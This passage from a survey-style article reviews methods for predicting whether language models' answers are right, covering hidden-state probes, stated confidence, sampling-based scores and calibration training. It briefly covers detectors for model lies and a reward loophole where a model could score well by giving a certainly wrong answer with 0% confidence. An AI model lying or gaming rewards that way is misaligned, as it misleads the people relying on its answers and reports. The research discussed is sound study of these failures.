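Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method with LLaMA 30B on simple statements and got 50–57%, which is close to chance. On the last layer, the probe's average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Those scores make the loss almost zero whether or not the sentences are true, so the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann used the step that Burns and colleagues had included to hide this difference, but it didn't work on their data.

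### Reading only the text

Most commercial models do not expose their hidden states. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduces APRICOT, a separate model that does not need them because it predicts confidence from only the text of the question and answer. On questions without a supporting passage, its calibration error was competitive with that of other methods, for both open models and models with black-box access.

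A predictor like this has no access to the internal workings of the model that answered, so it can use only information in the text, such as the subject, the difficulty of the question and whether the answer looks plausible. A test by Kapoor and colleagues suggests that this isn't a serious handicap. They trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate program computes to represent a text's meaning. These classifiers did about as well as the network trained on the model's frozen hidden states. That network may therefore have learned little that wasn't already in the text, at least from the last layer.

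### Truth, difficulty or topic?

A predictor can be accurate for several reasons. It might detect whether an answer is true. It might detect that a question is hard for any model, or that this model has seen little about the topic. Or it might have learned that this model often gets chemistry wrong, and give every chemistry answer a low score. All of these predict correctness on questions like the training questions, but they fail on different kinds of new questions.

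Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether SAPLMA's method detects truth. They rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30B, trained them on statements that were nearly all affirmative, and then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

| Test statements | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 |
| Negated facts | 0.37–0.41 |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies | 0.53–0.60 |

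A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 0.18 on the negated facts, because it would be wrong on every fact it had judged correctly without the "not". The real probes scored between 0.18 and chance, so they responded to negation, but far too weakly. Training them on other negated statements raised their scores only slightly above chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann think more varied training data won't fully solve this. People can only label statements whose truth they already know, and in such data truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that detected whether a statement is commonly believed would do very well in testing but would label popular misconceptions as true.

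The failure on negated statements seems fixable. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) addressed it in *Truth is Universal* with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The classifier may still be detecting some other property that coincides with truth, because their statements also needed known labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe's output need not be the model's belief, even if it is accurate. Similarly, someone could forecast the stock market accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs. This is a real problem for a theory of what models believe, but it matters less for an estimator, which only has to predict whether the answer is right.

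Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of the predictor's performance comes from the topic and difficulty of the question. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones and kept the original labels, so the predictor could learn which questions the model gets wrong but not how answers relate to questions. This predictor did about as well as the frozen network but much worse than the one trained on the real answers. The question alone therefore explains a good part of the performance, but the fine-tuned predictor also learns something about whether the answer fits the question.

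Difficulty can also be specific to a model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data. On the trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On the questions that only B got right, A's was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. Each predictor detected something about its own model, but the differences were only 5 and 7 points, so P(IK) probably measured mostly difficulty that the two models shared.

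*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives some evidence that hidden states contain information beyond how difficult a question is. A probe trained to pick the correct option was right more often than the model's own output, across both model families and all the benchmarks. Another probe, trained to predict which option the model would choose, was often over 90% accurate. The hidden states therefore carried information about the right option even in some cases where the model chose a different one. However, the probes were trained on questions from the same benchmark, labeled with the correct answers, so they could also have relied on patterns in how its questions were written.

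### New datasets

Cohen and colleagues ran the broadest of these transfer tests. They used nine models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 16 datasets covering trivia, common sense, science, mathematics, programming and questions with lists of answers. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic probe to predict from the hidden state after the question whether the model's answer would be right. On new questions from the same dataset, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.89 and was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are for the best layer in each case.

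Most probes performed near chance on datasets they were not trained on. The main exceptions were between similar tasks. Probes trained on one set of mathematics word problems worked well on the other two, sometimes as well as probes trained on those sets, and probes transferred similarly among the factual datasets. Probes also transferred better on instruction-tuned models.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several separate kinds of uncertainty, partly because the weight vectors of different probes are almost at right angles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with thousands of dimensions, very different weight vectors can give nearly the same predictions. The near-chance accuracies are better evidence, but they may overstate the failure because accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off. Suppose a probe scores every right answer in a new dataset above every wrong one,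 but scores all of them above the cut-off. If half of the answers are right, its accuracy is 50% even though its AUROC is 1. The results for SAPLMA and for P(IK) on arithmetic show that scores do shift between datasets in this way. AUROC values would show how well the probes still rank right answers above wrong ones.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, report a more encouraging result. They also read the hidden state after the question and before the answer, in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia predicted success on a range of other knowledge datasets better than the models' own stated confidence did. The two studies are compatible if probes transfer between tasks that draw on similar abilities, such as recalling a capital and recalling an author, but not between tasks as different as recalling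 a capital and writing a program.

Reasoning models make prediction from the question harder, because much of what decides the answer happens after the probe has read the hidden state. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, set to high reasoning effort. A linear probe predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.64, and a small network reached 0.76, so the hidden state still held some signal that the linear probe missed. But when the target was the share of answers that would be right, the network's performance fell more at high effort than the linear probe's did.

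Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, detecting when a model says something it has reason to think is false. They fine-tuned detectors on lies told by open models. On new kinds of cases, these detectors barely beat untuned models that were simply asked whether the model was lying, and larger untuned models often did better. An honest mistake isn't a lie, so the numbers don't carry over, but a fine-tuned predictor of correctness should also be compared with untuned models before anyone pays for the labels.

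### New models and the sister model

A probe trained on one model's hidden states works only for that model. Another model's hidden states may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, each number means something different. Replacing the model therefore requires collecting the new model's answers, marking them as correct or incorrect, and training a new probe.

A predictor that reads text can run on another model's answers, and in some cases it works at least as well as one built from the model that answered. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 did. Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for each of their two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, starting either from the model itself or from the other one. For model A, the AUROC was 0.863 from either starting point. For model B, it was 0.872 starting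 from B and 0.846 starting from A.

In these experiments, however, the training labels still came from the model under test. A predictor trained on an old model's answers would probably still rank hard questions below easy ones for a new model. But if the old model was right 60% of the time and the new one is right 90% of the time, its scores will be far too low. It will also misjudge the questions that only one of the two models gets right.

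Fitting a logistic probe takes very little computation, and each of Kapoor and colleagues' tuning runs took one to three GPU-days, which is also little by the standards of language models. Marking the answers as correct or incorrect usually takes more work than fitting the predictor, unless the questions come with reference answers that a program or another model can check against.

Collecting enough errors to train on also takes more marking as models improve. The models in Kapoor and colleagues' main test got at most about half of the written questions right, so 1,000 marked answers included at least about 500 errors. For a model that is right 95% of the time, collecting 500 errors would take about 10,000 marked answers, and those errors are likely to be harder for the marker to spot. Choosing harder questions reduces the marking needed, but the predictor's scores then need recalibrating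 for ordinary questions.

Kapoor and colleagues' tuned predictor comes closest to the sister model that Dhamani and Maher proposed. It is a language model that takes a question and an answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, even when a different model wrote the answer. APRICOT is similar but uses only text. Dhamani and Maher left open how to train the sister model, and this later research shows that ordinary supervised learning on a few thousand graded answers works.

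But neither predictor uses the main model's training data, and Dhamani and Maher wanted the sister model to judge both that data and the prompt. A predictor can only infer from marked answers which subjects the model has learned badly. This may be why changing the task has hurt predictors more than changing the model. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, starting from the wrong model lowered AUROC by at most 0.03, while training on trivia instead of story completion lowered it by 0.25 on story completion. A builder can train a sister model today for a task that has a supply of marked answers, but will need to mark more when users start asking for something else.

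## How reliable is a model's own statement of confidence?

A user can ask the main model to state, in words or numbers, how sure it is of an answer. This method is available through any service that returns text and needs no marked answers, whereas training a sister model takes a few thousand. Dhamani and Maher call such estimators model-generated.

### Three ways to ask

| What the model gives | Example of a prompt | Score |
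|---|---|---|
| A number | "Answer the question, then give the probability, from 0 to 1, that you are right." | the number |
| A phrase | "Answer the question, then rate your answer: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely or almost no chance." | a probability assigned to the phrase |
| True or false | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | the probability of the token "A" |

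The true-or-false version is P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues. Its score is usually

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

so token probabilities of 0.6 for "A" and 0.2 for "B" give 0.75. If a service hides token probabilities, a researcher can ask the question many times and count the replies.

Confidence phrases need to be translated into numbers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this in two ways: by using a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested, and by using marked answers to measure how often the model was right when it used each phrase. For GPT-4 on the science questions of SciQ, the calibration error (ECE) was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the measured ones. GPT-4 evidently didn't use the phrases as people do, but the measured values require marked answers. A third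 option is to define each phrase in the prompt, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does with ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

P(True) also depends on how the question is set up. In Kadavath and colleagues' base models, it was poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt and was usually near 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples made it well calibrated but improved its ranking of right and wrong answers less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them clearly helped on short answers, but helped less on programs and long mathematical solutions. Models of every size were also better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible.

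### Chat models in 2023

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, comparing stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probability. Many services did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated this as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. Their best-known finding is that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, but those probabilities were estimated from agreement among samples.

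These are the results on SciQ. "Four guesses" means the model listed four answers with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the one it gave the highest probability. The last two columns give the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, where higher is better.

| Model | ECE, samples | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | Area, samples | Area, four guesses |
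|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Asking for a single confidence number barely improved calibration here, and made it worse for both Claude models. Most of the gain came from asking for four guesses, perhaps because assigning some probability to the alternatives leaves less for the top answer. But the area under the curve fell for three of the models and hardly changed for the other two, so the stated confidence became more realistic without better separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the ECE was still between 0.20 and 0.37 with four guesses.

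In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight datasets, including arithmetic, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 down to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only a little better than chance.

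A low calibration error can be misleading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence on all of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only 0.064, even though its stated confidence gave no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The two papers don't really conflict. Tian and colleagues mostly compared stated confidence with a poorly calibrated alternative, on questions that test factual recall. Xiong and colleagues measured how reliable stated confidence was in absolute terms, and on harder kinds of tasks.

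Xiong and colleagues got more from sampling. With GPT-3.5, agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.73 over five datasets, compared with 0.56 for one stated number. On GSM8K the figures were 0.93 and 0.55. They then tried two ways of adding the model's stated preferences to the samples. The first weights each sampled answer $y_i$ by its stated confidence $C_i$:

$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(y_i = y)\, C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

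If a model answers "Canberra" in three samples, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "Sydney" in two, with 0.5 each, weighting the answers by confidence raises the score for "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.71. For GPT-4, this weighting improved AUROC over plain agreement on five of six datasets, but on GSM8K it cut AUROC from 0.84 to 0.41.

The second method, Pair-Rank, has the model list several guesses in order each time and ignores its stated percentages. It assumes that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability $P_u/(P_u + P_v)$, and picks the values of $P$ that best explain the observed orders. If "Canberra" comes before "Sydney" in four of five lists and there are no other candidates, "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.8. With GPT-4, average ECE fell from 0.120 under plain agreement to 0.069 under Pair-Rank, but AUROC only rose from 0.669 to 0.676. So the order of the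 guesses was useful for calibration even though the model's stated percentages were poor.

### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering state their confidence more accurately. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat versions built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and chose one of ten confidence ranges. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper prints identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the count may be slightly off.)

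Higher accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct answered 71.8% of questions correctly and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen answered 72.7%, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.129 and 0.042. Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the two highest confidence ranges for more than 80% of its answers. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its chat counterpart, 57% against 64%, but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

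To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, returned the edited text to the model and asked again. They obtained the version without explicit reasoning about confidence by cutting the text short. The results on TriviaQA were:

| Reasoning in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
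| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicit reflection on confidence matters little. Considering other answers matters most, which fits the benefit of asking for four guesses. But with the alternatives edited out, the reasoning contains only arguments for the final answer, which would make any reader more confident. Without the hedging phrases, the model almost always stated either 95% or 65%, which was worse calibrated but separated right from wrong answers better. The stated number therefore depends partly on the tone of the preceding reasoning.

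Ordinary chat models also improved when given three examples of this kind of reasoning in the prompt. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. But forcing a reasoning model to continue by adding "Wait" didn't reliably help, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The reasoning models were still overconfident on harder questions. R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence was rarely below 55%. On NonambigQA, the model got only 49% of questions right and had an ECE of 0.195. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it had an AUROC of 0.54.

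The confidence stated by small models without this kind of reasoning may give almost no information about whether an answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a value near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Frontier models on very hard questions

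The most regular figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale Labs computes a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. It uses a root-mean-square (RMS) version,

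$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \big(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big)^2}$$

which penalizes large gaps more heavily than ECE does. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of February 18, 2026. The last column below is the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
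|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

All five models were badly overconfident. The first three had similar calibration errors, but Gemini did only slightly better than a model that is always certain, while Claude and GPT-5 Pro did much better. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its RMS calibration error, so GPT-5 Pro's average confidence was at most about 81%, while Gemini's could have been as high as 96%.

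Newer models get more of these questions right. An undated table on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 55.5%. At that accuracy, a model that was always certain would have a calibration error of about 45, below every error in the February table. A falling calibration error on this test is therefore weak evidence that models' stated confidence has become more informative, and it would be useful to report AUROC as well.

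Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from mistakes in the answer key. In July 2025, the research group FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident. The questions are also deliberately very hard, so the errors are weak evidence of how well the same models state their confidence on everyday questions.

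### An internal state or a manner of speaking?

A model might write "90%" because its hidden states represent a high chance that its answer is correct. Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that stated confidence may instead reflect a learned style of communication, which would also make it sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

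The most detailed evidence for an internal state comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They put a trivia question, the model's answer and a request for a confidence rating into one prompt, and studied the hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it processed them. They concentrated on the line break directly after the answer. A language model reads from left to right, so the later request can't affect its hidden state at the line break. If that state already contains information about confidence, the model must have computed it before reading the request.

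Researchers first added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the hidden state at the line break. The stated confidence rose or fell accordingly, while the same change one token later had no effect. They then replaced the answer's activations with averages, which lowered the stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at only the line break reversed part of this drop.

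Both results could arise if the hidden state at the line break stored the content of the answer instead of confidence in it. To check, the researchers took that hidden state from a low-confidence question and put it into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions changed the stated confidence much less.

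Finally, the researchers stopped the last position before the rating from reading certain earlier tokens. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps because the information reached the rating through the many tokens in between.

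So Gemma seems to form a confidence estimate as it finishes an answer and retrieve it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for most of the tests, in the reasoning model Magistral Small. The estimate isn't just a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. (Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of about 75% for that position, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.)

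The model's stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), although Kumaran and colleagues call it a richer evaluation of the answer. Their experiments show that the stated confidence comes from a real internal state, but that state can be wrong about the answer.

A model's stated confidence in an answer is also only loosely related to how likely it is to give that answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, collected ten candidate answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 1,000 trivia questions. On only 592 questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be true. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a related finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in a model's hidden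 states that predicts correctness was at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence. Like the results from Cohen and colleagues' probes, this is only weak evidence that the two signals are separate.

Another experiment shows how strongly the wording of a prompt can affect a model's stated confidence. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, asked GPT-3.5 to count objects in a list. With an ordinary prompt, it stated 100% confidence in answers that were right about half the time. When they also instructed it to be very cautious and give most answers low confidence, answers rated 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those rated 10% were right about 10% of the time.

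The instruction improved AUROC as well as calibration, so it did more than lower the stated confidence equally for right and wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 had some information about which answers were doubtful, and its habit of saying "100%" hid it. The prompt asked for the answer and the confidence together, so the instruction may also have changed some answers. Still, both kinds of evidence are consistent with a model that has an internal confidence estimate and a learned, easily changed way of putting it into words. The raw number would then be a poor probability even when the internal estimate is useful.

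### Adding agreement: BSDetector

Agreement among samples can't flag an error that the model repeats every time, and a stated number is often stuck near the top of the scale. BSDetector, from Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, combines the two signals so that each can make up for the other:

$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

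$O$ measures how well the original answer agrees with five more answers, which the system samples at temperature 1, each with step-by-step reasoning. For each new answer, a small entailment model estimates the probability that it and the original do not contradict each other. This estimate makes up 80% of the comparison score. The other 20% comes from an exact-match score, which is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if they aren't.

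$S$ is the model's judgment of its own answer. When Chen and Mueller asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, it nearly always gave more than 90. They instead ask it to choose between "correct" (1), "incorrect" (0) and "I am not sure" (0.5), then ask whether it is really sure, and average the two scores.

An answer with agreement of 0.9 and two verdicts of "incorrect" scores $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0 = 0.63$. An answer with agreement of only 0.5 and two verdicts of "correct" scores 0.65, so the verdicts can reverse the order that agreement alone would give. But their effect is limited. A wrong answer that the model always repeats still scores 0.70 with two verdicts of "incorrect", and a system with a threshold of 0.6 would accept it.

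With GPT-3.5 Turbo, AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.655 for self-judgment, 0.689 for simple sampling and 0.817 for BSDetector, which combines self-judgment with sampling. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.831, 0.660 and 0.951. Part of the gain comes from BSDetector's use of step-by-step reasoning, which the simple sampling lacked. Without it, BSDetector's AUROC on GSM8K fell to 0.837. Only 47% of the original GSM8K answers were right, and they were given without step-by-step reasoning, so BSDetector was largely checking them against answers that used it. A model that already reasons before its first answer would probably gain less. BSDetector's two developers worked at Cleanlab, which has a commercial interest in such tools.

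### Dividing by rival answers: DiNCo

Wang and Stengel-Eskin address a different weakness, which they call suggestibility. A model with little information about a topic may rate whatever claim it is given as likely to be true. In their example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so their probabilities should total at most 100%, but they total 120%.

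Their method, DiNCo, has the model produce rival answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. Keeping the prompts separate matters, because a model that sees all the answers together can simply make the numbers add up to 100%. If $f(c)$ is the confidence in claim $c$, the corrected confidence in the original claim $c_0$ is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\!\Big(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, f(c)\Big)}$$

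where the sum runs over the rivals. The weight $w(c)$ comes from an entailment model. It is low for a rival that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original claim, so two wordings of "1990" don't count twice. With only the two birth years, the corrected confidence is $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$. If the total is below 1, the confidence stays as it is, since the list may have missed the answer the model believes.

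DiNCo then averages this with $s(c_0)$, the share of sampled answers that agree:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) + \tfrac{1}{2} s(c_0)$$

The table lists ECE first, then AUROC. Raw self-judgment is P(True), agreement uses ten samples, and DiNCo uses five samples and five rivals. The text-only version replaces P(True) with a stated number and prompts the model directly for a list of rivals.

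| Model and questions | Raw self-judgment | Agreement | DiNCo | DiNCo, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.097, 0.879 | not in the main results |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.089, 0.786 | 0.161, 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409, 0.617 | 0.170, 0.748 | 0.088, 0.762 | 0.079, 0.697 |

With token probabilities, DiNCo is better calibrated and ranks answers better than either self-judgment or agreement among samples alone. For Qwen3-8B, it also beat agreement among 100 samples while using only about a third more compute than agreement among ten. The text-only version still improves calibration, but for both commercial models it ranks answers worse than agreement alone. Someone who only wants to find the most doubtful answers would therefore do better to use agreement without the self-judgment.

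DiNCo also can't correct a firm misconception. If a model gives "Sydney" 95% and every other city almost nothing, the total is about 1, so dividing by it leaves the confidence in "Sydney" at about 95%.

### Varying the instructions: SteerConf

To address overconfidence and the effect of wording, SteerConf asks the same question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which uses SteerConf for comparison, reproduces the instructions. The milder cautious one tells the model not to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the stronger one adds that it should give almost all answers low confidence.

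If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five stated confidences, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of the five answers that match the most common one, the score is

$$C = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the five confidences are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so the last factor is 0.75 and the score is $0.70 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.42$. If all five confidences were 0.7 and all the answers agreed, the score would be 0.70.

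Zhou and colleagues report large gains on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, including a reduction in ECE of up to 39.8% on GSM8K with GPT-3.5. All three are old models that tended to be overconfident. The formula suits such models because the two factors after $\mu$ are never above 1, so the score is never higher than the average stated confidence. The correction would worsen calibration for a model that was already well calibrated or underconfident.

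The last factor also treats a change in confidence as a sign of doubt, when the model may just be following instructions. A model that gives 30% when prompted to be cautious and 90% when prompted to be bold gets a lower score than one that gives 90% regardless of the prompt, even if the first model is right more often.

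## Can a model be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Fine-tuning can change the confidence a model states, whereas prompts and formulas leave the model itself unchanged. In an early demonstration, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a confidence such as "61%" (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022).

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" set GPT-3's target confidence from its accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem, because nobody can observe the true chance that a single answer is right. The paper divided tasks such as addition and subtraction into types by number of digits and number format, then measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of each type. That accuracy became the target for every answer of the type. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57368 to 57,400, but the target is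 19% because it got only 19% of such problems right. A model that matched these targets perfectly would rank types of problem by difficulty, but it would give right and wrong answers of the same type the same confidence.

GPT-3 was trained on about 10,000 examples, then tested on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". The table gives the Brier score first, then the calibration error. Lower is better for both.

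| Confidence score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220, 0.164 | 0.155, 0.190 |
| Probability of the token "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337, 0.384 | 0.117, 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374, 0.337 | 0.104, 0.094 |
| Same number for every answer | 0.341, 0.311 | 0.153, 0.085 |

The stated numbers did best on questions with several right answers, although they were too low. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on those questions and 21% on the training questions, and it seemed to write only percentages it had seen in training. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers were no better than using the same number for every question.

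Another table in the paper gives Brier scores for what looks like the same method: 0.290 on the questions with several right answers and 0.127 on multiplication and division. A simple formula based on digits, operation and number format scores 0.297 and 0.177. By these figures, the stated confidence is barely more accurate than the formula on the first set and clearly more accurate on the second.

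Giving GPT-3 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning it, which suggests that it already had some information about its errors. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about later models. Before training, the model in that study was confident when it was wrong. Training made it uncertain in those cases, apparently by improving the link between an existing internal signal and the confidence it stated.

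Training a model to state its confidence belongs to two of Dhamani and Maher's families of methods. It is learned, because training uses answers marked right or wrong, and model-generated, because the model writes the confidence number. Users can get this number as easily as they could from a model without this training, but only someone who can fine-tune the model can improve its accuracy.

### Why a squared-error penalty rewards honesty

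Reinforcement learning needs no target for each type of problem. The model writes an answer and a confidence, and a reward depends on both. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. With a squared-error penalty, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true chance gives the smallest loss. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

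The penalty alone has a loophole. The loss that remains at $q = p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = 0$. A model could therefore avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward of 1 for a right answer. The expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

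If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best achievable reward is $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if "Canberra" has a 70% chance of being right and "Sydney" has a 30% chance, their best achievable rewards are 0.49 and 0.09.

Damani and colleagues show that other proper rules also work if they are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. The logarithmic rule is unbounded, so no fixed reward is large enough. For example, with a reward of 1, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right scores $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average if the model states 60% confidence. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, scores 0, so the model would do better by giving the wrong answer.

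### Results of reinforcement learning

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic rule anyway, but kept the model from exploiting it. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training rewards only the confidence. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions.

Damani and colleagues jointly trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state its confidence in the answers. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems.

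Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without the confidence reward, then with it. The "without" result comes from the original model for Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and from a model trained with a reward for right answers only for Damani and colleagues.

| Study and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA (training task) | 63.1%, 63.1% | 0.346, 0.023 | 0.586, 0.859 |
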